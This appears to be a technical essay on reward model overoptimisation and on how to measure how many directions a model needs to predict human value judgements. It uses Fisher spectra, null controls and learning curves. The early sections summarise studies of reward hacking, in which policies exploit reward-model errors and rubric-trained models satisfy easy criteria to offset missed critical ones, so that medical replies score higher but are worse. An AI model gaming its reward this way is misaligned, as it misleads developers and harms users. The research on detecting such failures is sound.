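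Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing replies with higher proxy scores would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose. This matches the harmless case in the two-attribute example, where the optimiser could only choose among typical outcomes. For the gold score to fall, the errors must have a different distribution or depend on the replies, as they would if raising the proxy score reduced some quality the proxy doesn't measure.

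*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization.

More recent work has measured how much additional comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* sampling reached, with *n* up to 8,192. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

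$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log *M* by only 1.4. The formula also implies that *K* should grow in proportion to log *M*, so a developer who wants to double the amount of useful optimisation has to square the number of comparisons.

The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and log *M* 99.0%, compared with 57% for a straight line. With noisy labels, log *M* fitted that proxy slightly better. The theory also treats the value of each response as independent of the others, so a response that nobody compared is average in expectation. The theory gives a limit on how much an optimiser can gain, but it doesn't describe how an optimiser could make things worse than at the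 start.

One response to over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons on the optimised model's replies and retrain the proxy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of this with small models. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. The best results came from pooling all the comparisons and restarting the language model from its original weights each time. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version.

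Retraining can also make things worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the language model exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting replies reinforces them. In the paper's small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true value. In the two-attribute example, a model that has no entry for *b* can't learn to reward it, however many comparisons a developer adds.

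Some developers now replace a learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing everything a reply should avoid is much harder. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that replies met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The drop is small, but the attributes that carried little weight didn't improve along with the others.

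*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger failure in medicine. When the reward was a weighted sum of criteria, models learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Their replies covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that training hadn't used. Grouping the criteria into dimensions that a reply must satisfy jointly meant that this substitution earned much less reward, and it improved appropriateness without reducing coverage.

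The experiments with gold models use another network in place of people. If the gold model also lacks some direction of human value, none of the curves will show a loss along that direction.

### Experiments that break a sloppy model

Collecting data on the sloppy directions can backfire if the model is too simple. White and colleagues tested this on the growth-factor signalling model, using the five experiments that Apgar's group had selected to determine all 48 parameters.

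They built a more detailed model with 70 parameters and used it to simulate the experiments, rather than running them on real cells. The detailed model replaces a standard shortcut for enzyme reactions with the separate steps behind it. They then fitted the 48-parameter model to the simulated data. A good fit would have had a total squared error of about 7,000 in units of the noise, or roughly one per data point. The error was never below 96,000, even though they had chosen reaction rates at which the shortcut should be off by no more than 10% for any single reaction.

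The new data made the parameters more certain, in some cases narrowing the uncertainty from a factor of a million to about 40%. But the model's own errors were now 3.7 times as large as the noise. With realistic error bars, its predictions covered nearly the whole range of possible results, so they were useless.

White and colleagues explain this with the eigenvalues. Leaving out a mechanism whose eigenvalue is λ adds about λ to the squared error. In the original experiments, the omitted mechanisms had too little effect to spoil the fit. The new experiments were designed to increase small eigenvalues, but they also increased those of the omitted mechanisms. The detailed model had about 60 eigenvalues above 1 under the new conditions, so no 48-parameter model could have fitted the data well.

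A second case used real data on how many cells in mouse intestines survive two doses of radiation. Survival depends on whether the larger dose comes first. A six-parameter model of DNA repair, fitted to 19 experiments, reproduced this effect, and its errors were about 0.8 times the noise. The researchers then ran 16 more experiments, nine under conditions chosen to determine the parameters and seven repeats. The model's errors rose to twice the noise, and it could no longer predict that the order of the doses matters.

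The additional data caused trouble only because the simple model couldn't describe all the conditions together, so fitting it to all of them forced a compromise. The original fit is still usable for the original kind of question. A reward model with too few directions might behave similarly. Training it on comparisons chosen to test what it misses could make it worse at judging everyday replies, unless the developer also increased the number of directions it can represent.

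### When sloppy models predict well

As the growth-factor model's success with the PI3K drug illustrates, a sloppy model can answer questions about conditions that its data never covered.

It succeeds if two conditions hold. First, the new prediction must depend mainly on parameter combinations that the old data already determined, as the PI3K prediction did. Kurniawan and colleagues warn that otherwise the prediction's uncertainty may be large or infinite, even if the data constrain some of the parameters well. A modeller can check this in advance, at least approximately, by calculating *g* for the new prediction and comparing it with the eigenvectors.

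The other condition is that any mechanism the model leaves out must stay unimportant. No calculation inside the model can confirm this, because a missing mechanism has no parameter and so no eigenvalue. In the mouse experiments, the problem became clear only after the researchers collected more data.

A reward model is likely to meet both conditions when people ask a chatbot for slightly different things than the raters did. Strong optimisation is a harder test because it changes which replies the model has to score. An optimiser chooses replies for their high scores, whereas the biologists chose to block PI3K for reasons other than an unusually high score from their model. If attributes compete for resources, the highest-scoring replies sacrifice attributes the model ignores.

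## How a direct measurement could be made

No published study appears to have measured how many directions a model needs to predict people's value judgements to a stated accuracy, though a few have done part of this. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) describes a test that reduces a language model's embeddings to a few principal components and fits a logistic regression to moral comparisons. Dong and colleagues plotted prediction loss on joke and sushi ratings against the number of embedding dimensions. The nearest precedent is *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, which reports accuracies for different numbers of PCA directions. All three studies count directions in texts or embeddings, and none identifies which combinations of weights the predicted choices depend on. A research group could do that with existing tools.

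### Fixing the questions, the people and the error

An effective dimension exists only for stated predictions and a stated accuracy, so the group should fix both before looking at any spectrum.

The questions could cover a dozen kinds of choice, such as whether to lie for a friend, how to split an inheritance, or how much risk to take with someone else's money. Some should have an answer that hardly anyone would dispute, like the choice between a safe recipe for cleaning a bathroom and one that produces chlorine gas, because ordinary chatbot data rarely include such pairs. The mix of questions affects the result, and a study of ordinary chat alone would probably find fewer dimensions. When Luo and colleagues tested which PCA directions helped with each part of RewardBench, mainly the first few helped with ordinary chat, many of the first fifty helped with reasoning, and the top hundred contributed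 more evenly to safety.

If 500 people judge 80 pairs each, the study collects 40,000 judgements, enough for four on each of 10,000 different pairs. At a minute per judgement, that is about 670 hours of work. Asking more people about each pair would show the majority's view more precisely, but it would leave fewer pairs, and the number of different pairs caps the number of directions the study can find. Everyone should also judge ten of their pairs again a few weeks later, to show how consistent they are.

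Log loss is a better measure of error than accuracy, which hardly changes when a model gets the size of a majority wrong. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. A tolerance of 0.005 per comparison is reasonable, since log loss rises by roughly that much when a model's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on near-even choices. The group should apply the tolerance to each kind of question separately, so that good predictions about inheritance can't offset bad ones about poison.

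### Calculating the sensitivities

For a reward head, the Fisher matrix has only a few thousand rows, so an ordinary computer can find its eigenvalues. The formula uses the true probability *p* of each choice, which nobody knows, so Shen and colleagues use the current model's prediction instead. An overconfident model can make a direction look sloppier than it is. If it predicts 99% where people agree 90% of the time, *p*(1 − *p*) comes out at about a ninth of its true value. The group should therefore first check the predicted probabilities against the repeated judgements and correct them if necessary.

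The full set of weights is harder, because the Fisher matrix of a reward model with 8 billion weights is too large to store. The group can instead use the kind of smaller matrix that Bauer and colleagues used for their image network, here with one row and one column per comparison. Let *h*ᵢ be the gradient of the score gap in comparison *i*, meaning the list of how much the gap changes when each weight changes. The entries are

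$$G_{ij}=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}\;\,h_i\cdot h_j$$

For a head, *h*ᵢ is just the difference between the two embeddings. Take the rater with weights of 2 on honesty and 1 on warmth, and the three comparisons used earlier to work out the Fisher matrix of a head, with differences of (1, −1), (3, 3) and (1, −2). They give

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.393&0&0.665\\0&0.002&-0.017\\0.665&-0.017&1.250\end{pmatrix}$$

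The eigenvalues are 1.61, 0.033 and 0. The first two are also the eigenvalues of the 2 × 2 Fisher matrix, and the third is zero because two weights allow at most two independent directions. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) notes that the two matrices always have the same non-zero eigenvalues.

The eigenvectors of the two matrices also correspond. *Neural Spectrum Alignment* (2019) points out that moving a network's weights along an eigenvector of the large matrix changes its outputs along the matching eigenvector of the small one. A person can therefore list the comparisons that each of these weight directions affects most and read them to guess what the direction is about.

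Without the probability factors, this kind of matrix is known as a neural tangent kernel. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain that the number of operations needed to compute it grows with the number of weights times the square of the number of examples. They estimate at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for a standard image network and the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet. With 10,000 comparisons and 8 billion weights, the same rule gives 8 × 10¹⁷, about a fiftieth as many. Storage is a bigger problem than computing time, because the gradients would fill 160 terabytes at 16 bits per number.

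Random projection reduces the storage. One version sorts the weights into a million random groups, multiplies each weight's gradient entry by a random sign, and keeps only the sum for each group, which shrinks the gradients to about 20 gigabytes. *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant* (Shukla, 2025) bounds the resulting error. With a million groups, the typical error in *h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ is at most 0.1% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. This hardly affects the large eigenvalues but could exceed the smallest, so researchers should repeat the calculation with a new random grouping and trust only the eigenvalues that agree.

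The Lanczos method can find just the stiffest directions by multiplying vectors by the Fisher matrix, without writing the matrix out. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) applies it to a language model at the start of reasoning training, taking the three leading directions from each half of the data. The method doesn't help with measuring the long tail of small eigenvalues, where the claims about human values differ most.

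Other work suggests that the rest is practical too. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method, also based on gradients, for efficiently estimating how individual comparisons in large datasets affect a reward model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives a similar matrix for language models trained on preferences without a separate reward model, so the study could include those models too.

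All these sensitivities describe the effects of small changes to the weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning stays close to this regime if a penalty keeps the weights near their starting values, but the group would need to check this. Picozzi did such a check for a model's internal activity, comparing predicted and actual changes in output in 99 cases, and found that the actual change was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one. The same test on a dozen weight directions, some stiff and some sloppy, would take little extra work.

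### Keeping only the top directions

How much a model would lose without a direction depends on both the direction's eigenvalue and how far preference training moved the weights along it. If μ is the eigenvalue per comparison and *a* is the distance moved, undoing the movement raises the average loss by about ½μ*a*². The increase is about 0.005 for a direction with μ = 1 and *a* = 0.1, and the same for one with μ = 0.01 and *a* = 1.

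The group therefore has to test the directions by retraining the model along them. It can start from the model as it was before preference training, repeat that training with the weights allowed to move only along the *k* stiffest directions, and measure the loss on held-out choices. Doing this for *k* = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on gives a curve of loss against *k*. The effective dimension, for directions taken in this order, is the smallest *k* whose loss is within 0.005 of the unrestricted model's.

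Ordering the directions by ½μ*a*² instead might give a smaller number, as might using different units for the weights, which changes the eigenvectors. The test is therefore worth running with several orderings and scalings, and with *k* random directions for comparison. If the random directions do nearly as well, there is no reason to treat the stiff ones in particular as the directions of human values.

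The choice of test data matters at least as much. The measurement needs separate tests on new prompts, new people, and kinds of question absent from training. Even the test on new prompts is easy to get wrong, because several pairs often share a prompt and a reply, and splitting them up can put the same text in both the training and test data. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this overlap by holding out whole conversation turns rather than single pairs.

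A measurement can give a completely different answer on new kinds of question than on familiar ones. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that predicted the model's own preferences, then repeatedly removed the direction and fitted a new one. Predictions hardly got worse on familiar topics, but they collapsed after the first removal on topics left out of the fitting. Many directions carried some information about preferences, but apparently only one carried information that transferred to new topics. The experiment measured a language model's preferences rather than people's, but a reward model could easily behave in the same way.

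Finally, the group should repeat the measurement with reward models from several families and compare the models' predicted choices rather than their weights, which can't be matched up across different designs. Two models might both reach the tolerance with 20 directions and still predict different choices on the unfamiliar questions. In that case, 20 would describe how models fit the familiar questions but would be a poor guide to what people value.

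### Two spectra that look alike

Researchers often condense a spectrum into a single number, which can depend more on the rule used to compute it than on the data. Two spectra can illustrate this. In the steep one, the eigenvalues fall tenfold every two directions, so the *k*th is 10<sup>−(*k*−1)/2</sup> times the first. In the slowly decaying one, the *k*th is 1/*k*² times the first.

The most direct rule counts the eigenvalues at or above a noise threshold, the smallest value that the data can resolve. Suppose the first eigenvalue is 10,000 times the threshold. In the steep spectrum, the *k*th eigenvalue is the first divided by 10^((*k* − 1)/2), so the rule counts 9 directions. In the slow spectrum, it is the first divided by *k*², so the rule counts 100. Eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much data raises the first eigenvalue to a million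 times the threshold and the counts to 13 and 1,000.

The participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, misses this difference almost completely. With *r* = 10<sup>−1/2</sup> ≈ 0.316, the steep spectrum is a geometric series:

$$\frac{\left(\frac{1}{1-r}\right)^2}{\frac{1}{1-r^2}}=\frac{1+r}{1-r}\approx1.9$$

For the slow spectrum, the sum of 1/*k*² is π²/6 and the sum of 1/*k*⁴ is π⁴/90, so

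$$\frac{(\pi^2/6)^2}{\pi^4/90}=\frac{90}{36}=2.5$$

Other common rules give different counts again:

| Rule | Steep spectrum | Slow spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, first eigenvalue 10,000 times as large | 9 | 100 |
| Above the threshold, first eigenvalue a million times as large | 13 | 1,000 |
| Picozzi's soft count, in the same two cases | 8.5, then 12.5 | 157, then 1,570 |
| Directions that hold 95% of the total | 3 | 12 |
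| Participation ratio | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Total divided by the largest eigenvalue | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Only the threshold and soft counts change when more data is added. The last rule distinguishes the two spectra least well, so it is a poor way to count directions. *Fisher Width* (2026) calls it the "effective Fisher dimension" and uses it to bound how well a model generalises, and it may well suit that purpose.

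Real matrices show the same disagreement. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) measured text-by-text matrices for Llama 3-8B, using 500 texts unrelated to preferences. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest one gave between 2.4 and 5.2, and they concluded that the model has "fewer than six effective degrees of freedom" when trained through a single position in the text. But on the same matrices, it took between 176 and 199 directions to account for 95% of the sum. For a smaller model, they describe a spectrum that collapses by more than fourteen powers of ten within the first few directions. This can't be right if 95% of the sum takes at least 296 directions, as they report in the same passage.

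Shukla found that the participation ratio of an image network's kernel stayed between about 1.0 and 1.3 as the number of pictures rose from 1,000 to 50,000. He presents this as a constant "spectral dimension" that reflects low complexity. But a constant ratio need not reflect low complexity, because by his own theorem the ratio settles at a constant for any power law steeper than 1/*k*. That includes the slow spectrum, even though the number of directions it can resolve grows without limit. The networks were also untrained, so a ratio near 1 can occur without any learning.

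Small samples distort the participation ratio as well. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that, for *P* examples with *Q* measured features each and a true value of γ, the usual estimate is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma$$

If the true number of dimensions is 100 and the embedding has 4,096 entries, 100 comparisons give an estimate of about 49, and 1,000 comparisons give about 89. A study with little data will therefore tend to find few dimensions, whatever the true number is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that noise can raise the estimate, because it adds a similar amount of variance to every direction.

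Both papers remove the effect of noise by measuring twice. Each product in the calculation combines one number from the first measurement with one from the second, so independent errors cancel on average. The group could do this by measuring once with each half of its raters. It should also plot every count at 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and publish the whole spectrum so that others can apply their own rules.

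### What the same method finds where there are no values

A steep spectrum or a small *k* is hard to interpret without knowing what the method gives when human values are not involved. Three null comparisons would each rule out a different explanation for such a result.

The easiest control is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs and train again. This leaves nothing to learn, so accuracy on new pairs should fall to 50%. But the head's spectrum may hardly change, because the labels affect it only through *p*. If the spectrum for real choices is similar to the spectrum for shuffled ones, its shape comes from the texts.

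Another null replaces each embedding with a random vector drawn with the same variances and correlations as the real embeddings. In an untrained head, these vectors have the same spectrum as the real embeddings, but they contain no information about the texts' content. Independent random entries would be too weak a null. With 10,000 comparisons and 4,096 entries per embedding, their eigenvalues would span only a factor of about 20, whereas Mao and colleagues found that real text embeddings have a steep spectrum before anyone adds labels.

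The most informative null uses the same pairs of replies but asks a different question about them. A computer can label which reply is longer, and people can judge which one contains fewer factual errors. Length is a single quantity, so the method should find close to one direction for it. If it needs 30 directions to predict length, then needing 30 to predict values is unremarkable. Factual accuracy depends on a huge number of unrelated facts, so the method should find many directions for it. If it finds only 20 for both values and accuracy, it probably can't detect many more than 20.

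Another reason to check length is that raters may favour longer replies. The influence-function study suggests building test sets for such biases, such as a set of pairs in which the better reply is always shorter. A stiff direction that fails on those pairs is probably measuring length.

### Planting values of known complexity

The group also needs to check how many considerations its analysis can detect. It can simulate raters whose choices depend on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 considerations, have them judge the same pairs, and make them as inconsistent as the real people were on repeated judgements. It can then run the whole analysis on the simulated choices. If raters with 10 considerations and raters with 100 both come out at about 10, a result of 10 for humans would be consistent with either number.

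Counting directions by where accuracy stops rising could easily give too low a number. In Eldagla and colleagues' test with ten planted qualities, the fitted model's accuracy stopped rising at four directions, so this method would have missed more than half of the qualities.

Written rules would be a harder and more realistic test than preferences planted along directions in the embedding, because nothing would guarantee that the embedding represents the rules. A language model could judge the pairs by a list of 100 rules, such as "prefer advice that doesn't name a brand" or "don't reveal a secret to spare someone embarrassment".

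The size of the test set limits how small an effect the study can detect. Suppose that adding a direction corrects 2% of the predictions and makes another 1% wrong. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, and it takes about 2,700 test comparisons for that rise to be three times its standard error. If the direction affects a tenth as many predictions, in the same proportions, it takes about 27,000. Random prompts are therefore impractical for finding considerations that are rare but important, and the group would have to write questions specifically about them.

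### Looking for an elbow

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a much simpler test: fit a model to more and more comparisons and see when its predictions stop improving. If values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should level off near 150 comparisons, according to the post.

Fitting a reward head is ordinary logistic regression, and there the loss falls smoothly. Let *F* be the Fisher matrix of *N* comparisons for a head with *k* weights. With enough data, the errors in the fitted weights have a covariance of *F*⁻¹. An error of Δ*w* raises the expected loss on a new comparison by about ½Δ*w*ᵀ(*F*/*N*)Δ*w*. Averaging over the errors gives

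$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\tfrac{F}{N}F^{-1}\right)=\frac{k}{2N}$$

*Finite-sample analysis of M-estimators using self-concordance* (2018) gives the classical formula for excess loss, with a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/*N*. For ten weights, the formula gives an excess loss of 0.1 at 50 comparisons, 0.033 at 150 and 0.011 at 450. Tripling the data divides the excess loss by three, and there is no threshold at 150.

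A graph of this curve would still seem to have an elbow. If someone plots *k*/(2*N*) from *N*₁ to *N*₂ comparisons so that the curve fills a square frame, its slope passes through 45 degrees at √(*N*₁*N*₂). On a graph that runs from 50 to 450 comparisons, the elbow is at 150. If the graph runs to 5,000 instead, the elbow moves to 500. The number of dimensions, *k*, cancels out, so someone could find the predicted elbow at 150 on the first graph however complex the values are.

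Another problem is that *k* counts stiff and sloppy directions equally, because the matrix *F* cancels in the formula and every weight adds 1/(2*N*) to the loss. A head on an embedding with 4,096 entries has *k* = 4,096 even if human values are extremely simple. The test would measure the post's ten dimensions only if the researchers already knew which ten to use.

The formula also fails for small samples. If the answers were coin flips, *k* weights could fit 2*k* comparisons perfectly half the time, and the best-fitting weights would then be infinite. This is a real threshold, at about 20 comparisons for ten weights, but it too depends on how many weights the researcher fits. The problem is worse when choices are nearly certain. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) reviews guarantees for logistic regression, one of which has a factor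 that grows exponentially with the largest possible score gap.

The learning curve can still be useful if the group looks at its slope. Suppose the fit includes a penalty on large weights, matched to their typical squared size *s*². A direction with eigenvalue μ per comparison then adds

$$\frac{1}{2N}\cdot\frac{N\mu}{N\mu+1/s^2}$$

to the expected loss. Adding this up over all directions gives the soft count divided by 2*N*, so directions that the data can't yet resolve contribute little. The three possibilities now come apart. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the excess loss falls by a factor of 100 if there are exactly ten directions and the data already resolve them all. It falls by a factor of 68 under the steep spectrum, and by only 10 under the slow one.

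This assumes that the weights are about equally large in every direction, which may well be false. The group would also have to estimate the loss of a perfect model, because the excess is measured from that loss. But even a rough estimate is enough to tell a factor of 10 from a factor of 68. Telling 68 from 100 would be much harder, so the slope is better for ruling out a slow spectrum than for confirming an exact number.

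### Results that would settle the question

The case for few directions would be strong if about 20 directions reached the tolerance on every kind of question, including kinds left out of training, and if that number stayed roughly the same across models and as the data increased. The method would also have to find about 100 directions for simulated raters with 100 considerations. A wide gap in the spectrum after the twentieth eigenvalue would strengthen the case further, as long as the gap did not also appear with shuffled labels or random embeddings.

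If the number of directions kept rising as the group added kinds of question, the better conclusion would be that there are many directions. The group could add its dozen kinds one at a time, in several random orders, and record the number after each. A rise from 15 to 18 over the last six kinds would suggest that the group had found nearly all the directions, and a rise from 60 to 120 that most were still missing. The simulated raters are a useful check here too, because if the method gives 120 directions for raters with ten considerations, it is probably counting noise.

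Some results would favour neither answer. Human choices might give the same curve as judgements of length, or the count might vary more between models than between values and facts. People might also contradict themselves so often on the repeated pairs that the measurement could not detect even 100 planted considerations.

A reward model seems quite likely to need few directions for new prompts of a familiar kind and many more for unfamiliar kinds. If a model needed 10 directions for advice on loans between friends and 200 for questions about inheritance and euthanasia, a developer who intended to optimise a system against that model should plan for at least 200.
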